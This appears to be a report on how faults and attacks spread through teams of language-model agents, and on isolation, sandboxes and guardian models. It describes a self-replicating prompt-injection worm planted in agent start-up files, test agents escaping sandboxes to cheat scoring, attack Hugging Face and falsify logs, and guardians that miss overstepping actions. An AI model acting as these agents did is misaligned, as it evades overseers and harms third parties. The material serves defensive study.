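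An agent that sets tasks for others may do more damage than one that carries them out. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent at a time faulty in systems that write code, in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. MetaGPT solved 26.8% of problems when its coder was faulty and 22.0% when its product manager was. In Camel, where a "user" agent instructs an assistant, the figures were 29.3% with a faulty assistant and 25.3% with a faulty user agent. The test had only 164 problems, so differences of four to five points are suggestive at best.

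The largest study of hubs, *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026), simulates populations of agents playing the naming game. Two agents meet, each picks one of two words, and both score if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. Asking a live model for every move would have been too expensive, so the study used response probabilities that earlier researchers had extracted from four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

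To simulate an attack, Passaro and colleagues started with 10,000 agents that had all settled on one word, then replaced some with committed agents that always used the other word. They looked for the smallest share of committed agents that converted the population in at least half of the runs. In the network with the most uneven distribution of links, the median share was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they held random positions and 35% when they held the least connected ones. An operator with such a network would gain far more by protecting the best-connected agents than by spreading the same effort evenly.

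For most of the models, populations on these networks were also easier to convert than fully connected ones, so removing links doesn't necessarily make a population safer. The naming game is unusually favourable to an attacker, though, because neither word is wrong and no agent has a reason to resist, whereas an agent can check something like a delivery time.

### Why studies disagree about the best layout

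Huang and colleagues found that hierarchies coped best with a faulty agent. They tested six existing systems, two for each of three layouts, and made one agent faulty by either rewriting its profile so that it would make subtle mistakes or inserting errors into its messages. Average performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchies, 10.5% in flat systems, where agents talk to each other as equals, and 23.7% in chains. In their conclusion, they report different figures for hierarchies, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two ways of introducing errors, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gaps.

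Chen, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *MedSentry*, found that decentralised teams were the most resilient to a malicious agent. They gave teams of five agents harmful medical requests and replaced one agent with a malicious one that invented citations and evidence. A model scored the results against principles of medical ethics. Scores fell by less than 3% in decentralised teams, by 3 to 6% in teams with a leader or with successive layers, and by about 9% in teams that shared one pool of information. Decentralised teams under attack still scored higher than teams with any other layout that were not attacked.

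By contrast, a mesh gave no protection in the tests by Xie and colleagues. An outdated notice about a data source reached every agent in both meshes, both stars and one of the two chains, and 89% of agents in the other chain.

The results in *MESA* (2026) also favour meshes. It measures how often an attack succeeds when the attacker corrupts a single link. In customer service tasks, the average success rate was about 35% in chains and 10% in meshes.

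| Study | What goes wrong | What the researchers measured | Least affected | Most affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | One agent makes mistakes in its work | Quality of the final result | Hierarchies | Chains |
| Chen and colleagues | One agent gives malicious medical advice | Ethics score | Decentralised teams | Shared pool |
| Xie and colleagues | One agent receives an authoritative false notice | Share of agents relying on it | One chain (89%) | All other systems (100%) |
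| *MESA* | One link carries corrupted messages | Attack success per link | Meshes | Chains |

The most important difference is probably whether the other agents can recognise the fault, since otherwise the links between them carry errors but no corrections. In one of the hierarchies that Huang and colleagues tested, two debaters work on the same problem and a judge compares their answers, whereas in a chain no other agent does the faulty coder's job. The hierarchy's advantage may therefore come from having two agents do the same work, which a mesh or even a chain could also include.

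Inserted errors sometimes improved the debate system's results. Huang and colleagues explain that an obvious mistake can prompt other agents to ask for a correction, which also fixes mistakes that were already there. But a comment claiming that somebody had already corrected the bug could mislead all six systems, including the hierarchies, into accepting faulty code. The comment resembles the notice about the data source, which looked authoritative and was hard for the agents to check.

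*MESA* offers similar evidence. Average attack success reached 35% in customer service but only 7% in debate. The paper attributes this to customer service agents each holding different facts, so one corrupted link can mislead the supervisor, whereas debaters are all given the question. An operator should therefore be more willing to cut a link when the receiving agent can't check what arrives, and less willing when that agent does the same work independently.

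When agents can't check a claim, the network's layout seems to matter less. In *Colosseum* (2026), several hostile agents repeated the same false claim about a colleague, for example that it was away all week. In most layouts, belief in the claim rose roughly with the number of hostile agents. *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports significant harm from injected misinformation in chains, full networks and teams whose planning agent chose the links.

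The choice of measure also affects the rankings. Chen and colleagues scored only the leader's verdict in centralised teams but the whole discussion in decentralised ones. A bad contribution lowers the score less when the grader reads it alongside four good ones than when it has influenced the only answer being graded. This can't explain the shared pool's poor result, because the grader read the whole discussion there too. The standard test also lasted only one round. In longer runs, the loss in centralised teams had grown to 17 to 19% by the third round, while decentralised teams still lost only 2 to 3%.

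*MESA* counts success per link, which favors a mesh because each link carries only a small part of what an agent reads. But a mesh of five agents has 20 links, while a one-way chain of five has four. If the customer service rates applied to teams of that size, an attack would succeed on two links in the mesh and 1.4 in the chain, on average. An attacker who can choose the link might do just as well against the mesh. A compromised agent would corrupt all of its outgoing links at once. The choice of measure also mattered in *Colosseum*, where the team's overall schedule could suffer less than the spread of the false belief would suggest.

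Many comparisons of network layouts also change the decision rule. In *Corrupting Ties* (2026), for example, fully connected and mesh teams decide by majority vote, while in the star, the chain and the cycle a single designated agent decides. If a mesh does better under such rules, the reason may be the vote rather than the layout, because one corrupted agent can mislead the agent that decides but can't outvote four others.

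The labels are also unreliable. Xie and colleagues class AutoGen as a mesh because all of its agents read one shared conversation. But AutoGen also selects which agent speaks next, so a map of who controls the turns could equally show a hub. They class MetaGPT as a chain, although its later agents read the output of several earlier ones, and Chen and colleagues describe a version with a shared information pool. Huang and colleagues use "hierarchy" for a structure that includes debaters who answer each other, while Xie and colleagues class CrewAI's "hierarchical" process as a star.

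Systems with the same network shape can behave very differently. LangGraph and CrewAI are both star networks, but when Xie and colleagues presented false claims as company policy, the attack succeeded in 100% of runs on LangGraph and 32 to 52% on CrewAI. How each framework routes and reuses messages evidently matters at least as much as the shape of the network.

### Adding a check to a weak layout

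An operator may be able to repair a vulnerable layout without replacing it. Huang and colleagues tried two additions. The Challenger is an extra instruction in every agent's profile that lets the agent question what others send. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts all messages and corrects their errors. The table shows the share of coding problems solved by a chain of an analyst, a coder and a tester.

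| | No addition | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Coder with a faulty profile | 43.3% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Errors inserted into messages | 40.9% | 72.0% | 67.7% | 73.8% |

With a faulty profile, the two additions together recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 points lost, or 96.4%. The Challenger alone recovered most of the loss without an extra agent, and it lowered performance by at most a point or two when nothing was wrong. These gains are larger than the reported gap between chains and hierarchies.

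This kind of repair works well for programming, because an agent that can program can find a bug by reading the code. Questioning an outdated company notice would help much less if no agent had access to the current one. The Inspector also reads and rewrites every message, so it has more influence than any hub in the original chain.

### What segmentation costs

In the twelve-agent example, six summaries replace 96 messages. Whoever writes a summary has to guess what the other groups will need and may leave out the detail that would have exposed an error.

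*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) studies malicious users and did not test how failures spread between agents, but it reports how many tasks strictly segmented teams completed. In these teams, two to four specialists each hold only some of the tools and communicate only through an orchestrator, the agent that plans the work and hands it out. With GPT-4o, they completed 95 to 98% of harmless browser tasks, compared with 93% for a single agent. In programming, they completed 38 to 48%, compared with 58% for a single agent and 70% for an orchestrator with one executor that reported back after every step.

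Programming may be harder to divide than browsing, where clicking, typing and scrolling are already separate actions. The test had only 50 harmless programming tasks, so even the drop from 58% to 38% is barely larger than chance would produce.

Dividing the work also made the teams more likely to carry out harmful requests. A single agent completed 10% of harmful browser requests, while the teams of specialists completed 27 to 38%. The orchestrator broke each request into single steps, and none of the specialists saw enough of it to refuse. When the orchestrator directed one executor instead of several specialists, the rate was 5% or less, so the star layout alone didn't cause the increase. In programming, however, every team with an orchestrator did worse than the single agent.

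Hagag and colleagues conclude that no design is safer in every case. Attack success differed by a factor of up to 3.8 between designs that did harmless tasks about equally well, so an operator who tests only whether a new design still completes its tasks could miss a large loss of safety.

Fewer links can also slow agents down. In the naming game, Passaro and colleagues found that agents who each had four neighbours took up to 12 times as long to agree on a word as a fully connected population. In their tests with the model QwQ-32B, agents with 16 neighbours never took more than 1.8 times as long. A moderate number of links may therefore preserve most of the speed, although agreeing on a word is much simpler than preparing a recommendation together.

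The gateway adds a risk because it becomes the new hub. If it fails, the groups can no longer work together, and if an attacker takes it over, the attacker can use it to send false claims to every group. A simple program that checks fixed fields is hard to take over with text because it doesn't follow instructions in its input, but it can't tell whether a delivery time is true. Checking the meaning of free text requires a language model at the gateway, and a hostile sentence can manipulate that model.

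## Isolating agents from files, networks and credentials

If a malicious instruction gets past a gateway, an agent may follow it. Isolation limits the damage without relying on a language model's judgement. For example, if the mailer's account can only send to the manager's address, instructions in a PDF can't make the mailer email anyone else.

### Six layers

The process layer separates an agent's running programs from the rest of the machine. A container does this while sharing the host computer's operating system. A virtual machine has its own operating system, which usually makes it harder to break out of.

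The file-system layer determines which files an agent can read and which it can change. In the purchasing team, the reader could have read-only access to the suppliers' PDFs and no access to the order history.

The network layer determines which addresses an agent can contact. Without network access, the reader agent can't fetch further instructions from a web page linked in the PDF or send documents to the supplier.

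The credentials layer covers passwords and access tokens. An agent can use a service without holding the password if a program outside its container adds the password to each request. In Wu and colleagues' RogueHandoff-20 benchmark, each agent ran in a fresh container with no external network and read-only system files, while a relay on the host machine supplied the credentials for the model provider. A hijacked agent can't copy a password it never receives, but it can still misuse any access the relay allows, so a relay for the mailer would also have to check the address.

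The memory layer controls which notes an agent carries from one session to the next. Start-up configuration is the set of files, such as the agent's operating rules, that the software loads into the model's context at the start of every session. Hostile text does more harm in these files than in ordinary ones because the model treats it as the operator's instructions.

| Layer | What it can break | What it leaves open |
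|---|---|---|
| Process or container | Damage to other programs on the machine | Messages, shared files and network connections |
| File system | Persistence, and reuse through files | Messages |
| Network | Entry from websites, reuse through unplanned connections, damage outside the system | Every service the agent can still reach |
| Credentials | Damage in other accounts | Harm within the rights the agent keeps |
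| Memory | Persistence between sessions | Spread within a session |
| Start-up configuration | Persistence with the operator's authority | Spread within a session, and hostile text in other files |

None of these layers prevents an agent from adopting another agent's error, because they control what an agent can do, not how it interprets a message. An agent in a sealed container would still accept an incorrect delivery time of six days and repeat it in its next message. Isolation is weak against honest errors, except where it keeps an agent from writing them into a shared file.

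*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents are safer when a system's structure enforces its boundaries than when those boundaries depend on the model following a prompt. *AgentWorm* tested both approaches against the same attack, so its results allow a direct comparison.

### A worm on a real agent platform

The target was OpenClaw, open-source software that people install on their own machines to run a permanent AI assistant. It gives a model access to a shell, a browser, files and more than 50 messaging services. At the start of every session, it loads a file of operating rules into the model's instructions without checking who wrote the rules.

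The researchers ran unmodified OpenClaw on a private network. The hostile text arrived through a web page, an add-on from a community marketplace, or a direct message from another agent. It contained instructions for one of three harmful actions, such as collecting information about the machine. The researchers tested five models, with 50 trials for each combination of model, route and action, or 2,250 trials in total. An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the hostile text in its start-up file, carried out the harmful action after a restart, and passed the text on during an ordinary conversation.

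| Model | Saved the text | Ran the harmful action | Passed the text on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

Add-ons were the most effective route, with a success rate of 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. Even Kimi K2.5, the most resistant model, was infected through add-ons in 53% of trials. Repeated attempts also raised the success rate. Each trial allowed up to three attempts, and the first succeeded in only 22 to 62% of trials, depending on the model. When agents interact frequently, an attacker gets many attempts, so a model that refuses once may offer little protection over a week.

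All five models passed the text on more often than they ran the harmful action. So in at least 2 to 7% of trials, the agent was a carrier that spread the infection even though its own harmful action failed. The gap was widest for Kimi K2.5, which often saved the hostile text and then refused to run the commands in it. A monitor that checks only for harmful actions would miss these carriers.

In a separate test, the researchers restarted infected agents five times. The hostile text was still in the start-up file in all 90 runs, and the agents ran the harmful action after 78 to 90% of restarts on average, depending on the route. This result is still compatible with agents removing the text about 3% of the time, but for planning, operators can assume that almost no infected agent will recover unless someone cleans it.

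The researchers also followed 90 chains of infection over up to five agents. Chains reached an average of 4.8 agents through add-ons, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. When agents had to pass on the instructions in their own words, the instructions became vaguer and lost their claim to authority with each retelling, while an add-on or a web page gave every agent an exact copy. Limits on browsing and installing software therefore remove the routes on which hostile text survives best, but it can still spread through direct messages.

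OpenClaw's design only partly explains the add-on attack's success. An adapted version of the attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with MiniMax-M2.5 on Hermes Agent, a separately developed platform, compared with 91% on OpenClaw. Hermes scans add-ons for dangerous commands and loads their full text only when an agent needs it. The scanner blocked the original add-ons every time but passed the adapted ones.

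### Three defences against the worm

The researchers tested defences with four of the five models, leaving out Nemotron. They ran 180 trials of each defence. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 65% of trials on these four models.

| Defence | What the agent could no longer do | Saved the text | Ran the harmful action | Passed the text on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
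| Rules: general caution | Nothing, it was only asked to take care | – | – | – | 55% |
| Rules: treat outside content as data | Nothing | – | – | – | 53% |
| Rules: never change own configuration on outside instruction | Nothing | – | – | – | 37% |
| Execution limits | Run shell commands, apart from a few that read files or show the date | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Sandbox | Make lasting changes to files on the host machine | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

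The rules came from instructions that OpenClaw users share, and each set includes the earlier ones. With 180 trials, the difference between 55% and 53% is too small to mean anything, but the drop to 37% is real. In the failures that the researchers inspected, the model usually found the rule and the hostile text in the same file, gave them equal authority and followed whichever was more specific. That tended to be the hostile text, because it was written as numbered steps.

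OpenAI reports a far larger effect from instructions in preliminary tests on its own agents. In a hacking test, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its earlier level when they ran with the system prompt and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. The test changed the software along with the prompt, so the drop may not be due to the instructions alone. It also measured how often agents overstepped on their own, so it provides little evidence about agents whose instructions an attacker has rewritten.

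The table's 0% attack success rate for execution limits is misleading. The researchers either allowed only six harmless shell commands or switched the shell off completely. No harmful action ran in either case, so by their definition no attack succeeded. But OpenClaw writes files with a separate tool, which the limits didn't cover, and the infection spread almost as well as before. If each carrier meets five agents per cycle, as in the AgentWorm projection, it still creates about 3.5 new carriers.

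The 0% result for harmful actions may not hold generally either. In the defence tests, all three harmful actions relied on shell commands outside the permitted list. But earlier, the paper describes one of them as working without the shell, which would let it survive this defence. An attacker who avoided the shell could therefore do damage through the same carriers.

The sandbox ran every tool in a temporary container and deleted the container's files when the session ended. Hostile text never reached the real start-up file, so the next session began clean. Because this result follows from the design, the researchers considered a small number of trials enough. They excluded attacks that break out of the container.

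The 0% spread rate also depends on the test, which checked whether an agent passed the text on in a new conversation, where only text saved in files could still influence it. A container doesn't stop an agent from repeating a hostile message within the same session. The self-replicating text that Lee and Tiwari wrote in 2024 needed no files, so this kind of sandbox would probably do little against it.

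The sandbox also has a drawback that the experiment didn't measure. An assistant that can't save changes can't remember a user's preferences, and the purchasing team couldn't keep its notes file from one week to the next. An operator could make an exception for the notes file, but a false delivery time or a hostile sentence could then persist there. Zha and Wang's design is less restrictive because it seals only the start-up files, which are the most dangerous, and leaves the others writable.

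Few operators seem to use these protections. The researchers found 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files published on GitHub, including templates and backups. None switched on the sandbox, three restricted commands, and 51 required a login to reach the agent. A login doesn't stop hostile text that arrives through a session already logged in. The true share is uncertain because people who publish their configuration may be less careful than others, but few users get a protection that is off by default.

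### Separate containers with shared connections

A sandbox around each agent isolates it from the others only if nothing else connects the sandboxes. Wu and colleagues at Tencent found the shared network in mini-SWE-agent during a wider audit of 14 test setups, covering coding, browsing, desktop, mobile and business tasks. They read the published code and settings and ran five experiments of their own. These are some of the results:

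| Setup | What was separate | Connection between agents |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent with Docker | Containers | Shared network by default |
| SWE-bench Pro, scoring | Names of result files | Shared workspace, where one attempt could overwrite another's files |
| WebArena through BrowserGym | Browser sessions | Shared accounts and application data |
| Harbor with Docker | Containers and networks | None on the path tested |
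| Inspect with generated Docker settings | Containers | None by network, which the settings switch off |
| τ-bench, retail tasks | Data for each trial | None in the loading step tested |

In the mini-SWE-agent test, the container could still run programs after losing its network, so removing network access closes this path with little disruption to tasks that need no outside resources. It wouldn't help with shared accounts in WebArena, because the agents need the network to use the website they are being tested on. Each WebArena agent would need its own account and its own copy of the data.

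Shared data can connect agents that never run at the same time. If one agent leaves text in a web shop's product reviews and nobody resets the shop, an agent that starts the next day can read it. An operator who checks only for connections between running containers would miss this link.

The name of a benchmark or framework doesn't show whether its agents are isolated, because their connections depend on how someone installs it. Wu and colleagues found public instructions for running the same kinds of test on several hosting services. Their audit doesn't show how common such connections are, because they chose the cases and confirmed only a few by experiment. They also didn't test whether agents find the connections without help, though the Hugging Face incident shows that agents did so at at least one company.

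### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran hacking tests with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sandbox without direct internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the one exception was an internal service for software packages, which agents could reach because they needed to install software.

Because that service didn't keep its users' activity separate, it connected the agents to each other. It also had its own internet access, so this one exception weakened the agents' isolation both from each other and from the outside world.

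According to Wijk and colleagues, over 50 agents joined the message board on this service within a few hours of its first message. Of the roughly 1,200 that eventually used it, about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. They had a strong reason to do so because 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These 198 tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the board.

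Wijk and colleagues found that the message board also let the agents reach milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. If agents can find each other, a test of one agent in one sandbox would underestimate what a sandbox has to withstand.

Messages on a shared board also changed what agents were willing to do. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated because running code on Hugging Face's systems went beyond its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. Other agents read the board and refused to take part. With better isolation, none of them would have had to decide whether to take part.

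OpenAI could have closed the connection when it rebuilt the service after the crash in early July. Staff removed exposed credentials and blocked a known way of gaining extra rights. But agents could still reach the service and write to it, so they soon had a new board and internet access again.

Credentials were a further weak point, including some that did not belong to OpenAI. Agents found 14 valid Hugging Face access tokens that users had accidentally made public. Better protection of OpenAI's own credentials could not have kept agents from misusing those tokens, so only controls at the network layer could have prevented that step.

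The agents had some success tampering with logs. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both findings can be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts Wijk and colleagues evaluated.

### What OpenAI changed

In its August report, OpenAI starts from the assumption that any single barrier can fail. The changes to its research systems include:

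- High-risk agents can no longer reach the internet, either directly or through another service. Where a task requires web content, they use a service that supplies stored copies.
- Untrusted code runs in virtual machines. One set of network controls works at the sandbox and an independent set works in the surrounding computer cluster.
- Additional controls are meant to stop agents from changing their own network limits.
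- OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces the supporting services that agents can still use.
- OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to test these systems regularly for gaps, and others that would let staff stop all tests of a certain type at once.

Two layers of isolation help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose each layer has a usable gap 5% of the time. Both are open at once only 0.25% of the time if the gaps are independent, but 5% of the time if one wrong setting opens both. A persistent agent makes gaps more dangerous because it can keep trying until both layers are open at once.

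A smaller failure followed within a month, on September 20, when an agent in training used a misconfigured network service to get limited internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that OpenAI's monitor flagged the behaviour in less than 15 minutes, but the automatic stop didn't work, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later. Under OpenAI's August plan, staff were supposed to pause an activity after a severe alert if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

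The September case is better evidence about monitoring as a backup for isolation than OpenAI's replay of the July attack. OpenAI had improved its monitors with the July attack in mind, so the replay was likely to go well. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay the new monitor raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In September the alarm was also early, and the delay came after it.

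In October, OpenAI went further and moved the training and most of the testing of its most advanced models off the live internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls the replacement, which consists of stored web pages and simulated online services, an "offline world". According to Diario TI, agents keep their browsers and programming tools but can contact only authorised agents. The separation isn't complete, because staff need some connections to run and monitor the experiments.

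OpenAI then had teams of its strongest hacking agents attack isolated copies of this infrastructure, with access to the code and settings. The agents found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. This was a much harder test than the one in *AgentWorm*, which assumed that the container would hold. The findings also mean that the earlier barriers had gaps even after the August changes. Outside evaluators have warned that they haven't verified all the repairs.

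### What isolation costs

Isolation adds moderate computing overhead in the few designs with published figures. *IsolateGPT*, a 2024 design by Yuhao Wu, Franziska Roesner and colleagues, runs each app that a language model uses in its own environment and sends all requests between apps through a central hub. It added less than 30% to the running time of three-quarters of the test queries. If each agent in a chain of five takes 30% longer, the whole run also takes 30% longer, so the percentage doesn't grow as agents are added.

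The bigger drawback of isolation is often that the system can do less. *CaMeL*, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates the model that plans a task from the one that reads untrusted content, and uses ordinary software to check what may be done with the data. It completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test of agents that handle things like email and banking, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *IsolateGPT* and *CaMeL* both protect a single assistant, so their figures are only a rough guide to teams of agents that must constantly exchange results.

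Asking a person to approve risky actions takes time, and people tend to remove restrictions that annoy them. One OpenClaw user cited in *AgentWorm* spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and then went back to weaker settings. Broken restrictions can also give false confidence. Another user found that permanently approving one harmless command also approved the program that runs all the others.

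Vendors can reduce this burden by building the limits in. *Codex サンドボックスの内部* (Bolin, 2026) explains that OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs commands on the user's computer within user-controlled limits on file and network access. For permanent OpenClaw-style agents, OpenAI combines this sandbox with automatic review and a separate identity for each agent, so staff can revoke an agent's access without locking out the person it works for.

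Isolation has slowed research for the developers of the most capable models. OpenAI says that the work after the Hugging Face incident came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure. After the September failure, it suspended training for the rest of the month. Developers also have to build an offline world and keep it up to date, and an agent can't learn from it how a live website reacts to something new.

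Isolation becomes harder as more people are involved. An OpenAI security engineer wrote anonymously on X that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments, which need many outside resources. Each change can open a new connection. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that fully disconnecting AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify this burden for a company acting alone. Anthropic, however, had begun to restrict live internet access for its newest models two weeks before OpenAI cut it off.

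## Guardian models that check other agents

Even if isolation keeps the mailer from writing to the supplier, the recommendation can still contain a wrong delivery time. Catching that kind of error requires checking the meaning of what the agents write, which is what a guardian model does.

### What a guardian reads and decides

Like a judge model, a guardian needs the PDF as well as the reader's summary to notice that six weeks became six days. But the PDF also contains the supplier's hidden sentence, which could influence the guardian just as it influenced the reader. Designers therefore have to choose what to show the guardian besides the message, such as the user's request, the earlier conversation or a written policy.

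A guardian can reach four kinds of verdict:

- pass the message or action unchanged;
- rewrite it, or return it to the sender with an objection;
- block it;
- escalate it to a person or a stronger model.

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), a system from Oracle, uses "reflection" instead of rewriting. The message goes through, but the agent also receives the guardian's objection and can correct itself. If several checks disagree, the system applies the strictest verdict, so one mistaken check can block a harmless message.

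### Where it sits

| Position | In the purchasing team | Main advantage | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each agent | Five guardians, each checking what one agent receives | Each can apply rules for that agent's job | Patterns that only show across several agents |
| At a gateway | One guardian checks all messages | One policy and one log for everyone | Anything that travels through the notes file instead |
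| Over shared memory | One guardian checks every new note | False claims don't persist in the file | Direct messages |
| Before risky actions only | One guardian checks emails before the mailer sends them | Fewest checks | All spread between agents before that point |

Anthropic uses the last position in its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users accepted 93% of the agent's permission requests, so the company let a model take over the approvals. The agent can read files and edit them inside the project without a check. The guardian, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, judges everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

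It works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement and blocks an action when in doubt, and the second reasons more slowly about the actions the first flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two together 0.4%. But adding the second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the first stage alone missed 6.6% and the two together missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two together could be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guardian identified the danger but interpreted something the user had said too broadly, for example treating a request to tidy up some code as permission to overwrite its history.

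*Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary on besthub.dev, reports far worse figures from a stress test with deliberately ambiguous permissions. In the test, 81% of unauthorised actions got through and 20% of permitted ones were blocked. Because the test focused on borderline cases, these results don't contradict the figures from ordinary use.

Claude Code can also hand work to subagents, and the guardian checks both when the work is handed over and when it comes back. The first check is needed because the subagent receives the main agent's order in place of the user's request, which makes any task look authorised. When the subagent finishes, the guardian reviews everything it did, in case hostile text compromised it. If the guardian finds a problem at this stage, it adds a warning but still delivers the result, so a bad result can reach the main agent. Anthropic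 has since turned the system on by default for several of its plans, as its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports, and stopped charging users of those plans for the guardian's tokens.

### A listener and a coordinator

*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) describes guardians designed for agents from different vendors that share one conversation. In this setting, no vendor can rely on the others' security, and each agent sees only its own part of what happens. The design therefore divides the work between Sentinels, which look for threats and report them, and a Coordinator, which sets the policy and decides what to do, for instance whether to quarantine an agent.

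A Sentinel can run beside a single agent, at a gateway, or as a "continuous listener" that receives a copy of every message. Operators can combine these placements. A listener adds no delay but can't stop a message, so on its own it only monitors.

The prototype monitors messages between agents. Three agents plan a trip, and one of them, playing a vendor, posts an instruction to ignore earlier orders. The Sentinel raises an alert, and the Coordinator drops all further messages from the vendor. The other agents may already have read the first message by then.

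Gosmar and Dahl tested how well the Sentinel detects attacks in individual messages. They had another model, Grok 4.7, write 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages, and compared three detectors: a set of four fixed text patterns, a behavioural check for bursts of messages and repeated probing, and a small language model running on a laptop. All rates are per message.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless messages flagged |
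|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns | 26% | 10% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 84% | 11% |
| Gemma 4 with patterns and behavioural check | 84% | 17% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43% | 2% |
| Qwen3 with patterns and behavioural check | 55% | 12% |

Combining the simple detectors with Gemma added only false alarms, because Gemma had already caught every attack they matched. Letting only the two most precise patterns act alone and leaving the rest to Gemma worked better. This gave the same result as Gemma by itself and used 89 fewer model calls.

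Qwen's poor result was mostly due to its alarm threshold. After Gosmar and Dahl tuned the threshold on half of the messages, Qwen caught 69% of the attacks in the other half, up from 40%, while false positives rose from 2% to 4%. An operator who replaces the model behind a guardian will therefore probably need to recalibrate the guardian.

Gemma caught all 100 attempts to steal data but only 68 of the 100 attacks involving false or unsupported statements. It had to check those statements against its own knowledge, which wouldn't include a supplier's delivery time, so it would probably do worse in the purchasing team. In a separate set of longer conversations, the behavioural check wrongly flagged all 25 conversations in which someone repeated a question for a legitimate reason.

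The 11% probably overstates the rate in everyday traffic, because many of the harmless messages were designed to resemble attacks. Speed is a more definite problem, since Gemma needed over nine seconds per message, which Gosmar and Dahl consider too slow for holding back messages in a live conversation. They didn't test collusion or detection across several agents, so their results can't show how far a Sentinel would limit a cascade.

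### From a written policy to a verdict

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QuadSentinel*, try to make a guardian's decisions easier to check. Before the agents start, GPT-4o breaks the operator's written policy into statements that are either true or false and combines them into rules. "Do not publish sensitive information" becomes:

not (the content is sensitive and the action publishes it)

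Every message and action then passes through four components:

1. The state tracker updates the facts. Testing every statement each time would be slow, so it picks the five closest in meaning to the new message, plus any that the rules for the current tool require. GPT-4o-mini marks each of these as true or false, and the others keep their earlier values.
2. The threat watcher gives each agent a score from 0 to 4, which rises by one after suspicious behaviour and falls by one after clearly safe behaviour.
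3. The policy verifier tests the rules against the facts. If the content is sensitive and the action publishes it, the rule is broken, and the verifier reports which facts broke it.
4. The referee, again GPT-4o-mini, weighs the broken rules, the message and the agent's score. If it wants to block, the stronger GPT-4o reviews the decision. A blocked agent receives the reason and can try something else.

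In the purchasing team, a rule might forbid agents from passing on instructions from suppliers' documents. If the tracker recognises the hidden sentence as such an instruction, the guardian can stop the reader's summary. The wrong delivery time breaks no rule, so the guardian lets it through. Yang and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent creates thousands of empty files. The guardian allows this because their policy has no rule about using up resources.

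The logical check is exact, but language models supply the facts it uses and make the final ruling. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks for information about dark net markets and the tracker wrongly records an illegal activity. The verifier finds a broken rule, but the referee overrules it because the agent has a clean record and is only searching. The outcome is right, but it depends on a model's judgement, which the rules were supposed to make less important.

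The main test gave a team of agents called Magentic-One the tasks in AgentHarm, a collection of 176 harmful tasks and their harmless counterparts. In the table, precision is the share of blocked tasks that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful tasks that the guardian blocked.

| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 91.5% | 97.4% | 85.2% | 2.3% |
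| No review by a stronger model | 83.0% | 74.6% | 100% | 34.1% |
| No threat watcher | 86.4% | 90.0% | 81.8% | 9.1% |
| Every statement tested each time | 88.9% | 92.0% | 85.2% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-235B in all roles, no stronger reviewer | 86.4% | 84.8% | 88.6% | 15.9% |

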